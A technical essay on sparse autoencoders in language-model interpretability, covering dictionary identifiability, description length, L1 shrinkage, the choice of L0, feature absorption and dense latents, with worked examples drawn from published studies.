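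With two features on, uniqueness fails if a code may contain negative numbers. The vector 0.4v₁ + 0.2v₂ also equals 0.2v₁ − 0.2v₃ and −0.2v₂ − 0.4v₃, and all three codes have two entries. ReLU latents can't be negative, which leaves only the first. So the coherence condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary, since the sign restriction can make a code unique when the condition isn't met.

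The neuron basis passes the test more easily than any SAE. Its axes are perpendicular, so μ is 0 and every vector has exactly one code, however many neurons are active. A unique code for a given dictionary is therefore not an advantage of SAEs over neurons. An SAE with more latents than dimensions achieves a lower L0, but its code is guaranteed to be unique only when it is sparse enough.

In realistic dictionaries, the coherence condition can require very sparse codes. Consider 25,000 unit directions in 768 dimensions, the size of one SAE for GPT-2. For any N unit directions in M dimensions, the average squared cosine between different ones is at least (N − M)/(M(N − 1)), here about 0.00126. Some pair must therefore have an absolute cosine of at least about 0.036, so the coherence condition can't guarantee uniqueness beyond k = 14, well below that SAE's L0 of 65.

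The coherence condition covers the worst case, and other results allow more active latents. As O'Neill and Klindt explain, compressed sensing theory requires on the order of K log(N/K) dimensions, provided the dictionary roughly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. With K = 65 and N = 25,000 this is about 390, well below 768, but the theory does not specify the constant factor. Training does not ensure that a dictionary roughly preserves these lengths, so one would have to check each dictionary.

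### Whether the dictionary itself is unique

In an SAE the dictionary is unknown too, and a unique code for each dictionary doesn't imply a unique dictionary. But the data do determine the dictionary if only one of the three features is on at a time. The activations then lie on three rays, and an SAE with one active latent per input needs a decoder direction along each ray.

Suppose instead that exactly two features are always on, each with strength 1. Since v₁ + v₂ = −v₃, the only activations are −v₁, −v₂ and −v₃. An SAE with these three directions as its dictionary reconstructs them perfectly with an L0 of 1, whereas the true dictionary needs an L0 of 2. Minimising L0 would give the wrong dictionary, with each latent standing for a pair of features.

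A proof that the dictionary is identifiable therefore has to restrict which features can occur together. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, write the data as a matrix of nonnegative strengths times a matrix of feature directions, and assume that:

- each input contains at most a fixed, small number of features;
- a feature that is on has, on average, a strength that is not negligible;
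- of the inputs that contain a given feature, the share that also contain any other given feature is much smaller than 1/√n, where n is the number of features;
- the feature directions are nearly at right angles.

Any two decompositions of the same data that satisfy these conditions have nearly the same directions, apart from order, scale and feature splitting, in which several directions in one decomposition combine into a single direction in the other. The theorem does not require knowing n, which may exceed the number of dimensions. But it applies only to decompositions that meet the conditions, so if the network's own features violate them, the theorem gives no reason to prefer those features to a different dictionary that satisfies the conditions.

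The third condition is strict. With 25,000 features, 1/√n is 0.6 per cent, so far less than 0.6 per cent of the inputs containing one feature may contain any particular other one. In synthetic tests with 256 features in 48 dimensions, Chen and colleagues found that the share of features their training method recovered fell sharply as this overlap approached 1/√n, which is about 6 per cent for 256 features. They also trained SAEs with 66,000 latents on the MLP output of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Among the most strongly active latents in one layer, the directions their method found recurred across three training runs more often than those of a TopK SAE. The directions found by an SAE with an L1 penalty recurred more often than their method's in three of four such comparisons.

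*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* also uses recurrence across runs to define identifiability, without requiring true features. Two SAEs trained separately on unlimited data must learn approximately the same dictionary and codes, apart from the order and sign of the latents. The paper proves that they will if both reconstruct almost every input with small error and if the combinations of active latents and the latents' strengths are varied enough. Each decoder must also roughly preserve the length of any code that uses only latents active on at least one of two observed inputs. The remaining disagreement goes to zero with the reconstruction error, as long as the other quantities stay fixed.

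The accompanying experiments compare a standard TopK SAE with three modifications. The first allows negative latents, the second adds a penalty that encourages the decoder to preserve lengths, and the third adds an encoder that refines its code in five steps. The researchers measured the average cosine between matched directions from two runs and the overlap in active latents. The overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either. Both sets of activations had 768 dimensions, and all the SAEs had 4,096 latents.

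| SAE | Synthetic data: cosine | Synthetic data: overlap | Pythia-160M: cosine | Pythia-160M: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| With negative latents | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Also with length penalty | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Also with five-step encoder | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 |

On synthetic data built from random directions, all three changes together made two runs nearly identical. The TopK SAE was at a disadvantage on this data because the true strengths could be negative and its latents could not. On activations from the language model Pythia-160M, the version with all three changes had the lowest reconstruction error of the four but the least agreement between runs. The researchers attribute this to optimisation difficulties. Another possible reason is that real activations are not sparse sums of 4,096 fixed directions, in which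 case lowering the error need not make two dictionaries more similar. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

Agreement between runs is only a minimum requirement. If two SAEs learn different dictionaries, at most one can be the dictionary the network uses, but they can also agree on one it does not use. In the example where pairs of features are always on, every run that minimised L0 would find the same three wrong directions.

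### Codes as messages

The second argument does not assume that there are true features. Ayonrinde and colleagues imagine sending activations to someone who already has the decoder. The sender transmits the latents, and the receiver reconstructs the activation from them. For each active latent the message has to contain its identity, which takes log₂ D bits if there are D latents, and its value, which takes B bits at the chosen precision. The length of the message is therefore at most about

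L0 · (B + log₂ D) bits.

Their principle is a version of Occam's razor: among SAEs with similar error, choose the one with the shortest description.

In the three-feature example, with B = 7, describing one active latent takes 7 + log₂ 3 = 8.6 bits, while describing two neurons takes 14. Two active latents take 17.2 bits, so the SAE saves bits only when features seldom occur together.

Ayonrinde and colleagues apply the formula to an open-source SAE for layer 8 of GPT-2, with 25,000 latents and an L0 of 65. They compare the SAE with sending the raw activation and with using a dictionary that is a much larger version of the list of training vectors, with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so naming one sequence takes 128 · log₂ 50,257 = 1,999 bits.

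| Message | Calculation | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 65 × (7 + 14.6) | 1,405 |
| Raw activation | 768 × 7 | 5,376 |
| One latent per sequence, as printed | 7 × 1,999 | 13,993 |
| One latent per sequence, by the formula | 7 + 1,999 | 2,006 |

The paper's October 2024 version reports 13,993 for the last case because it multiplies two numbers that its own formula adds. The formula gives 2,006, which changes the ranking. A latent for every sequence now appears to give a shorter description than the raw activation, and one only 43 per cent longer than the SAE's.

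The comparison omits the bits needed to send the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues include them in their definition but drop them from the calculation, because a decoder of fixed size becomes negligible as the amount of data grows. This is reasonable for the SAE, whose dictionary takes about 154 million bits at 8 bits per number, or 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens. But a list of data points grows with the data. For a billion tokens, naming an entry takes only 30 bits, far less than the SAE's message, but the receiver also needs the entries themselves. Each entry is a vector of 768 numbers, which adds 6,144 bits per token, so description length rules out the list only if we count the decoder.

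The raw activation in this comparison is a residual-stream vector, so its 768 numbers are not neurons. Using GPT-2's MLP hidden layer would be a different test. Seven bits per number is also slightly too few, because residual-stream coordinates, unlike the SAE's latents, can be negative. With a sign bit for each number, the raw activation takes 6,144 bits.

A larger problem is that the SAE's message is lossy, explaining 93 per cent of the variance, whereas the paper treats the other two as exact. The raw coordinates would need far fewer bits if they were allowed the same 7 per cent error. For Gaussian coordinates of equal variance, information theory gives a limit of ½ log₂(1/0.07) = 1.92 bits each, or 1,473 bits in total, if many tokens are encoded together. Other distributions with the same total variance need no more. The SAE's total can also fall, to 1,103 bits, because the order of the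 65 active latents carries no information and ignoring it saves log₂(65!), about 302 bits. With equal error, the SAE's fourfold advantage thus shrinks to a message perhaps a quarter shorter. Both figures are upper limits, so they don't prove that the SAE's message is shorter.

### The shortest code is not always the sparsest

A wider dictionary may allow fewer active latents, but naming each one then takes more bits, which the formula includes and L0 does not. Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on MNIST digits. Narrow SAEs used most of their bits to transmit many values, while very wide ones needed extra bits to identify the active latents. SAEs of intermediate width gave the shortest description, and their latents resembled strokes.

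Here description length favoured the dictionary a person would probably choose, while reconstruction error and L0 did not. This result is evidence about images, however, because the SAEs encoded pixels rather than a network's activations. The researchers also judged what the latents represented by looking at a sample of them.

The on/off features A and B, which an SAE can encode with two latents or three, make the difference between L0 and description length exact. Suppose they are independent and each is on with probability 0.1. The message only has to say whether each latent is on. An on/off latent with probability p costs on average

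H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

With one latent per feature, L0 is 0.20 and the description length is 2H(0.1) = 0.938 bits. With separate latents for "both", "only A" and "only B", L0 falls to 0.19, but the description length rises to H(0.01) + 2H(0.09) = 0.954 bits. Minimising description length therefore means using two latents, even though three give a lower L0.

The extra 0.016 bits come from encoding each latent separately. A code that used the fact that the three latents are never on together would need only 0.938 bits again, because the two dictionaries carry the same information. If the sender didn't have to encode latents separately, both dictionaries would have the same description length.

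Ayonrinde and colleagues justify the rule by what they call independent additivity: the explanation of several latents together should be approximately the sum of their separate explanations, as "big", "blue" and "bouncy" combine in the description of a ball. Latents with a linear decoder have this property in one sense, because each adds its own vector whatever the others do, but neurons have it in that sense too. Ayonrinde and colleagues themselves say that sending the raw activations satisfies independent additivity, although elsewhere they describe dense activations as too entangled to interpret. The property can favour latents over neurons only if it applies to meanings as well as vectors. That requires showing that a latent's description remains accurate whichever other latents are active, which a count of bits can't do.

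### Dense, hierarchical and multidimensional features

Both arguments work best for features that are rare, separate and one-dimensional. A network may also use a feature that is on for every token and varies only in strength. The bit formula counts too many bits for such a feature. It adds 14.6 bits to identify the latent in a dictionary of 25,000, but a receiver who knows that the latent is always on needs only its value. The identifiability theorems don't cover this case either. The feature is on whenever any other feature is, which violates the overlap condition in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. The 2026 theorem requires every latent to have pairs of inputs that share that latent and no other, which is impossible if some latent is on for every input.

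Features that form a hierarchy fail the same conditions. For example, "bird" never occurs without "animal". Ayonrinde and colleagues note that an ordinary SAE can lower its L0 by learning "bird" and "animal other than a bird", which are never on together. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs concern animals and half of those concern birds. With these two latents, L0 is 0.10 and the description takes 2H(0.05) = 0.573 bits. A code could instead send "animal" first, and send "bird" only if "animal" is on. This takes H(0.1) + 0.1 · H(0.5) = 0.569 bits, although L0 is higher, at 0.15.

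The hierarchical code is slightly shorter because it accounts for the dependence between the two features. An ordinary SAE that encodes "animal" and "bird" as separate latents would need H(0.1) + H(0.05) = 0.755 bits. Keeping "animal" as a general category thus shortens the description only if the code allows for hierarchies. The researchers suggest decoders organised as trees, in which a latent can be active only if its parent is. They argue that people could still interpret each tree as a unit.

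A feature can also need more than one dimension. Suppose the two neurons represent a compass bearing as a point on a circle of radius 1, with all bearings equally common. A TopK SAE has twelve latents spaced 30 degrees apart and keeps only the most active one. Every bearing is within 15 degrees of a latent, and the SAE explains about 98 per cent of the variance. Its L0 is 1, compared with 2 for the neurons, and with B = 7 its message takes 10.6 bits instead of 14.

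The SAE does better on both measures, with a small error. But the network's variable is one continuous bearing, not twelve categories, and rotating all twelve latents by 10 degrees would give an equally good SAE. The error does not go to zero at a fixed width, so the 2026 theorem provides no reason to expect two runs to agree. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* itself describes SAEs as approximating curved surfaces with flat patches.

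The shortest code can differ from the network's own even when features are rare and one-dimensional, because code length depends on the text as well as the network. A and B, for example, are each on in 10 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, both are on in 1 per cent of inputs, and the shortest description uses two latents. If both are on in 4 per cent, a description with two latents still takes 0.938 bits, but adding a latent for "both" reduces this to 0.897. The extra latent starts to shorten the description when both are on in about 2.5 per cent of inputs. A different collection of documents could raise the overlap from 1 to 4 per cent, and the best dictionary would then gain a latent without any change in the network's weights.

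Whether the network processes "both" as something separate depends on its later layers. To test this, we can add the direction for A alone, the direction for B alone, or both to the activation, and compare the outputs. If the effect of adding both equals the sum of the separate effects, the third latent adds nothing to our understanding of the computation beyond the first two.

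## How a sparsity penalty changes what is reconstructed and what is learned

Sparsity costs something on every input, and for the L1 penalty we can calculate how much. Take a single latent whose decoder direction d has length 1, and an activation x = a · d with a > 0. The latent would reconstruct x exactly by taking the value a. If it takes the value z instead, the loss on this input is

(a − z)² + λz.

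The slope with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at z = a − λ/2. A latent can't be negative, so the best value is

z = max(0, a − λ/2).

With λ = 0.4 and a = 1, this gives z = 0.8. The squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 0.32, for a total of 0.36, compared with 0.40 for exact reconstruction. An encoder offset of −0.2 produces the best z for every a, so an SAE can learn it easily.

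Every active latent loses the same 0.2, so weak latents lose a larger share. A latent that should be 0.4 drops to 0.2, and one that should be 0.15 drops to zero. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues measured this shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), using SAEs trained on the MLP hidden layer of a one-layer language model. The reconstructed vectors were systematically too short, and more so as λ increased. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that L1 training reduced magnitudes by up to about 25 per cent at an L0 of about 22.

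The loss of weak latents removes more of a signal that is spread over many latents than of one carried by a few. Suppose a signal of length 1 is spread equally over n latents with perpendicular decoder directions, so that each should have the value 1/√n. With λ = 0.4, the signal keeps 80 per cent of its length if one latent carries it, 60 per cent if 4 do, 20 per cent if 16 do, and none if 25 do. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) contains a similar theorem and applies it to text in which a model reasons step by step. A recurring word such as "wait" can supply one strong, stable cue, while the reasoning itself may vary along many directions, so the L1 penalty favours a latent for the word. The paper uses the theorem to motivate its experiments and doesn't claim that it models a trained SAE. If the 25 parts always occurred in the same proportions,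 an SAE could avoid this loss by learning one latent for their sum.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried scaling the latents back up after training on the same one-layer model. They froze the encoder and decoder directions of an SAE trained with an L1 penalty and learned only a new scale and offset for each latent. This removed the shrinkage but improved reconstruction much less than a different training method did. The L1 penalty had evidently also led the SAE to learn worse directions, which rescaling cannot correct.

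### Designs that avoid shrinkage

Shrinkage arises because the L1 penalty grows with the size of a latent, when we only want to penalize its being active. Suppose we replace λz with a fixed penalty c whenever z is above zero. The best value of z is then exactly a if a² is greater than c, and zero otherwise. With c = 0.04 the cut-off is a = 0.2, so the same latents are active as under the L1 penalty with λ = 0.4.

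| Exact value a | Latent under L1 penalty | Squared error | Latent under fixed cost | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 | 0 | 0.0225 |

A JumpReLU SAE has this form, with a learned threshold for each latent. As with L0, gradient descent has no slope to follow when it adjusts the threshold, so training usually uses an approximate slope within a narrow band around the threshold. TopK SAEs don't need a sparsity penalty.

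Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced the gated SAE, which splits the encoder into two parts. One part, the gate, determines whether each latent is active, and the other estimates its size. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. Because an on/off gate has no useful gradient, they add a third loss term, which penalizes the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the input from the gate's weighted sums. The two parts of the encoder use the same directions and differ only in scale and offset, so a gated encoder is mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

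These designs still lose part of the activation. In the table, the fixed penalty removes the weakest latent just as the L1 penalty does, and a signal spread evenly over 25 latents is right at the cut-off under both. A TopK SAE, unlike a BatchTopK SAE, also has to allow the same number of latents for simple and complicated inputs. *Feature Starvation* found that nearly 14 per cent of a TopK SAE's latents were dead (they never fired), though the paper was comparing TopK with a method of its own. Thresholds also make a latent's value jump. If the threshold is 0.2, a weighted sum of 0.19 gives a value of zero, while a sum of 0.21 gives 0.21. Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out that the language model itself has no such jumps, and that they cause problems for methods that estimate a latent's effect from gradients.

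Gated SAEs nevertheless reconstructed much better. At many sites in models of up to 7 billion parameters, they needed half as many active latents as ordinary SAEs to preserve the model's predictions equally well, even though the ordinary SAEs were given 50 per cent more latents so that both kinds took similar compute to train. The difference in interpretability was much less clear. Raters scored 342 latents as 0 (uninterpretable), 1 (perhaps interpretable) or 2 (interpretable), without knowing which SAE each came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and the researchers concluded only that the two kinds were comparably interpretable.

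### The plot of error against L0

Researchers usually compare SAE designs by plotting a measure of error against L0. They train each design at several values of λ or k, which gives one curve per design. A design is considered better than another if its curve is lower at every L0. The choice of a point on the curve is treated as a matter of taste, depending on whether someone prefers the shorter explanations of a low L0 or the more accurate reconstructions of a higher one. The same plot can include a curve for top-k neurons if the SAEs reconstruct the MLP hidden layer.

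The error axis can show either the squared error in the activations or the damage to the model's predictions. A common measure of damage is the loss recovered,

loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model),

where L_model is the language model's ordinary prediction loss, L_SAE its loss when x̂ replaces x, and L_zero its loss when a vector of zeros replaces x.

Variance explained and loss recovered can rank SAEs in opposite orders. Suppose an activation has two independent coordinates, both centred on zero, with variances of 9 and 1, and later layers use only the second. An SAE that reproduces only the first coordinate explains 90 per cent of the variance but recovers none of the loss, while one that reproduces only the second explains 10 per cent and recovers all of the loss.

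*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) discusses a small set of directions in the residual stream that the model's final matrix, which turns the residual stream into predictions, maps to nearly zero. These directions account for a substantial part of the residual stream vector's length, so an SAE has to reproduce them to get a low squared error, even though they have little direct effect on which token the model predicts. They also have an indirect effect, because the model rescales the whole vector before applying the final matrix, so a large component in one of these directions makes all the others smaller.

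Loss recovered can also mislead, because zeroing out a whole layer can raise the loss so much that the damage from the SAE looks small by comparison. If the model's loss is 3.0 normally, 10.0 with zeros and 3.35 with the SAE, the loss recovered is 95 per cent. But the rise of 0.35 means the model gives the correct token, on a geometric average, only 70 per cent of the probability it gave without the SAE.

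### When the wrong dictionary has the smaller error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that too low an L0 makes an SAE's dictionary itself wrong. This contradicts the usual reading of the plot, in which L0 determines how much detail the SAE reproduces, while the dictionary stays equally trustworthy along the whole curve.

An example with two features shows why. Let features 1 and 2 have perpendicular directions f₁ and f₂, each of length 1. Feature 1 occurs alone in 40 per cent of inputs, both features occur together in another 40 per cent, and the remaining 20 per cent contain neither. Each feature has strength 1 whenever it occurs. The SAE has two latents, but only one can fire on each input.

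| Input | Share of inputs | Squared error with f₁ and f₂ | Squared error with f₁ and f₁ + f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 only | 40% | 0 | 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 40% | 1 | 0 |
| Neither | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.4 | 0 |

The true dictionary can reproduce only one of the two features when both are present. A dictionary with one latent along f₁ and another along f₁ + f₂ reconstructs everything. Training on reconstruction error therefore prefers the wrong dictionary, and on a plot of error against L0 it looks like the better SAE. (We met the latent for "both" earlier as a way to shorten a description.)

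The zero in the last column depends on the two features having equal strength. If feature 2 instead has strength 0.5 whenever it occurs, the latent along f₁ + f₂ leaves an error of 0.125 on those inputs, which is still less than the true dictionary's error of 0.25.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a more general result. Suppose the first latent of the true dictionary is tilted slightly towards f₂, so that its direction is f₁ + 0.1f₂, scaled to length 1. When both features are present at strength 1 and only this latent fires, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.80. When feature 1 is alone, the error rises from 0 to 0.01. The tilt therefore lowers the average error unless feature 1 appears alone more than about twenty times as often as the two appear together, and in that case a smaller tilt would lower it. For small tilts, the reduction in error is proportional to the tilt and the increase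 is proportional to its square, so some tilt always helps. The proof covers any number of perpendicular features and applies whenever some inputs contain more features than the number of latents allowed to fire. Gradient descent would then leave the true dictionary even if it started there.

### The toy experiments

The first experiment had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each present in 40 per cent of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f₀, was positively correlated with each of the other four, which were uncorrelated with one another. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then set the weights of a second SAE to the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired a positive component along f₀. When the researchers made the correlations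 negative, the components were negative too.

The negative components matter because most pairs of concepts in language rarely occur together. The paper's example is a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. The paper's theorem doesn't quite account for this result, because it assumes an SAE without offsets, where the favourable tilt is always towards the missing feature. The negative components probably arise because the decoder's constant offset can supply an average amount of f₀ on every input. A latent for a feature that seldom occurs with f₀ then reduces the error by subtracting some of that amount.

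A larger experiment used 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations and a true L0 of 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs with 50 latents at three settings:

- At an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features exactly.
- At an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture, and the latents for common features suffered most.
- At an L0 of 18, many latents were still correct, but others were mixtures.

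An SAE with too many active latents can reconstruct the same input in several ways, so low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that it has learned the true features. When too few latents are active, training favors other features because they give a lower error. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true dictionary restricted to the same L0.

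Whether further training could correct the mistake also depended on whether L0 started too high or too low. SAEs whose L0 moved gradually from 20 to 11 learned the true features, but those whose L0 moved from 2 to 11 still had many incorrect latents at the end.

The plot misleads only when L0 is below its true value of 11. At an L0 of 11 or more, the true dictionary has no error, so nothing can beat it. But in a language model nobody knows the true L0, and researchers tend to prefer a low L0 because fewer active latents make shorter explanations.

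Better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better latents when comparing SAE designs, either. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger artificial dataset with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, including hierarchies and correlated features, with about 34 features active at a time. Matryoshka SAEs learned the best latents but reconstructed poorly. They are trained to reconstruct the input from the first few latents alone, from the first few dozen, and so on up to the whole dictionary. Another design, which chooses latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next, improved its reconstructions by exploiting accidental overlap between feature directions, without learning the features. The benchmark has the same two authors as *Sparse but Wrong*, so it isn't independent support. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also reports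 that SAEs reconstructed synthetic data well without recovering the true features.

### Finding the right L0 in a language model

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose estimating the right L0 without knowing the features by averaging the absolute cosine between every pair of decoder directions. If two otherwise perpendicular latents each have a component of 0.3 along a third feature, their cosine is 0.09 instead of 0, so widespread mixing should raise the average. In the experiment with 50 features, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11. JumpReLU SAEs gave broadly the same curve, and their L0 stayed close to 11 over a wide range of sparsity penalties.

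They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on the language models Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b. For Llama, the average cosine had a clear minimum. For layer 5 of Gemma, it was nearly flat over a long range of L0 but rose steeply at the low end. In both cases, the steep rise began below an L0 of about 200. The SAEs also did best near that L0 on more than 100 sparse probing tasks. Most of the publicly available SAEs they surveyed had an L0 below 100, and they conclude that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

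Even a single SAE may have no one L0 that suits all its latents. At layer 12 of Gemma, raising L0 from 200 to 750 seemed to make some latents purer and others more mixed. A BatchTopK SAE uses one threshold for all latents, which can be too low for some and too high for others. JumpReLU SAEs, which have a threshold for each latent, did much better than BatchTopK SAEs at probing when L0 was high.

The experiments on language models are weaker evidence than the toy ones, because the true features are unknown and probing tasks have to serve as a proxy for them. The best L0 can also depend on the task. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested whether single latents of publicly available SAEs for Gemma-2-2B could identify the first letter of a word. The best results came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half,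 well below 200. The two studies don't contradict each other directly, because they used different SAEs and the letter task allowed only one latent per letter, but the difference in their results makes it hard to interpret 200 as the number of features in a typical activation.

The average cosine is also a reliable measure only if the true directions are close to perpendicular. If a model stores related concepts along similar directions, a correct dictionary will have a higher average than an incorrect one that leaves out the similarity. The neuron axes, and any rotation of them, score exactly 0, which is the best possible value. The measure can therefore help us choose between SAEs of the same design at different L0, but we can't use it to judge whether a learned dictionary is better than the neurons. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend it mainly for ruling out values of L0 that are clearly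 too low, alongside other tests where those exist. They reject description length as an alternative because it can compare only SAEs with nearly equal error, and at a fixed width the error changes with L0.

### Feature absorption

A sparsity penalty can favour the wrong latents even when L0 is high enough. In the example with two features, suppose both latents may fire at once. The true dictionary and the dictionary with f₁ and f₁ + f₂ now both have no error, but the second uses an average of 0.8 latents per input instead of 1.2, so any penalty on active latents still favours it.

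Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It happens when one feature occurs only in the presence of another, more general one. For example, an SAE could represent the word "short" with two active latents, one for "starts with S" and one for "short". It can instead activate only one, by adding the direction for "starts with S" to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent off. The general latent then appears to mean "starts with S" but really means "starts with S and isn't 'short'". The same thing happened earlier with "bird" and "animal other than a bird", where a code that allows for hierarchies could avoid it.

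They confirmed the cause with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions, one present in 25 per cent of inputs and the other three in 5 per cent each. When all four were independent, an SAE with an L1 penalty learned them perfectly. When the second feature could occur only together with the first, the first latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the second latent's decoder direction became the sum of the two features. For these two latents, this absorption lowers L0 from 0.30 to 0.25 and L1 from 0.30 to 0.27. L1 falls because one latent with an activation of √2 adds less to it than two with activations of 1. The reconstruction remains exact, apart from the slight shrinkage.

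The researchers found a clear case in an SAE with about 16,000 latents, trained on the residual stream at layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B. One latent appeared to identify words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81 (F1 combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of S words it activates on; 1 is perfect). It did not activate on "short", although the model can spell that word. A latent that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. This second latent's decoder direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" direction as the first latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about the same amount along that direction.

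To test whether the model used this contribution, they set the "short" latent to zero and measured how much less the model favoured S over other letters. The effect was far larger than that of zeroing any other latent. When they instead removed only the part of the latent's direction that pointed towards "starts with S" and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. Information about the first letter had therefore moved into a latent whose activations do not reveal it.

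Absorption occurred in every SAE tested, including hundreds published by other researchers. No SAE latent identified words' first letters as well as a linear classifier trained on labelled examples. Changing L0 mostly traded one kind of error for another. At low L0, the latents fired on few words with the wrong first letter but missed many with the right one, while at high L0 they missed few but fired on many wrong words.

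Absorption makes latents harder to use as explanations because the examples on which a latent fires don't include the cases where the feature is present but the latent stays off. A description such as "starts with S" can fit every example and still be wrong about when the latent is off. If a latent seemed to track deception, its being off wouldn't show that the model was being honest, since a more specific latent could have absorbed the feature. Polysemantic neurons have other faults, but ordinary training doesn't favor such gaps.

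A feature can also be divided without absorption. In another of the SAEs, one latent responds to words beginning with a lower-case "l" and another to words beginning with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues call this feature splitting. They don't regard it as a problem in itself, because both latents are easy to find and together cover the letter, without the arbitrary-looking gaps that absorption leaves.

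Matryoshka SAEs change the training loss to reduce the incentive for absorption. For example, one term of the loss might require the general latent, along f₁, to reconstruct the input by itself. When both features are present, that term is 2 if the latent stays off and 1 if it fires. This difference can exceed the reduction in the sparsity penalty from absorption. However, the full dictionary has a larger reconstruction error at a given L0, which makes these SAEs look worse on the usual plot.

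### Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

Sparsity training also leaves some latents that aren't sparse. Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it is active on more than 10 per cent of tokens, and some are active on up to half. Dense latents may be a failure of the method, since they are hard to describe from the text on which they fire and resemble the solution in which an SAE uses a few high-variance directions all the time. An L0 that is too high can also produce mixed latents. But the network may have variables that are relevant to almost every token, in which case a dense latent is the right way to represent them.

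Sun and colleagues tested whether training creates dense latents regardless of the data. They took an SAE for the residual stream at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace that its dense latents span, and removed that subspace from the activations. A new SAE trained on what remained had almost no dense latents. When they removed the subspace of an equal number of sparse latents, the new SAE still learned dense latents. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

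The experiment shows that dense latents come from particular directions in the activations, but not that the network uses those directions. Any direction along which the activations vary greatly on every token would give the same result.

Most of the latents that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. This is the pair ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) from the autoencoder that merely copies its input, and one of the two is active on almost every token. For these few directions, the SAE in effect copies a coordinate instead of encoding it sparsely.

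Sun and colleagues found that some dense latents are meaningful. Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context, which is information the model needs at every position. Others, near the end of the network, raise or lower the probability of all tokens that begin with a certain letter. One of these fires on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.

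The researchers also changed the latents in two further groups and observed the effect on the model. In one group, a pair of latents lies largely in directions that the final matrix almost ignores. Removing the pair changed how spread out the model's predictions were, but the change was much smaller when the researchers held the model's rescaling step fixed. This is consistent with these directions affecting predictions indirectly, through the rescaling step. Other latents in the same group had a negligible effect.

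The other group consists of pairs in the middle layers that seem to mark which of two topics in a text is current. One pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Steering the model towards one member of a pair moved its continuation towards the matching topic. A language model judge compared the continuations with examples of the two topics. For the eleven most responsive pairs, it found at most about 5 per cent of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, but 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that these latents bind to whatever the text is about, though they can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to put into words.

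Some dense latents therefore meet a demanding standard for real structure, because changing them alters the model's behaviour in a way that fits their description. For others, the only evidence is that they reproduce a direction of high variance. The topic pairs are a problem for the whole approach, because a latent that means "casino" in one text and "healthcare" in another has no fixed description, even if it faithfully reflects what the network does.

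## The first comparisons with neurons, 2022 to 2024

Researchers discovered absorption, shrinkage and the effects of a low L0 mostly from 2024 on. By then, many had adopted SAEs because in a handful of earlier comparisons, both people and language models could describe latents better than they could describe neurons.

The first encouraging results came from artificial data. In interim reports that began in 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues built activations out of known features and found that an SAE with an L1 penalty could recover them. They also trained SAEs on a one-layer transformer, where they had no list of true features to check against. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic credit Sharkey's team with concentrating on SAEs while their own team was still exploring several approaches. One of those approaches was to train models whose neurons would be interpretable from the start. The neurons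 in the resulting models typically fired one at a time but were still polysemantic, so their sparsity did not make them interpretable.

### How a language model scores a description

An SAE has thousands of latents, too many for people to judge by reading examples. Researchers therefore borrowed a method that Bills and colleagues had developed in 2023 to describe neurons in GPT-2. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to latents in four steps:

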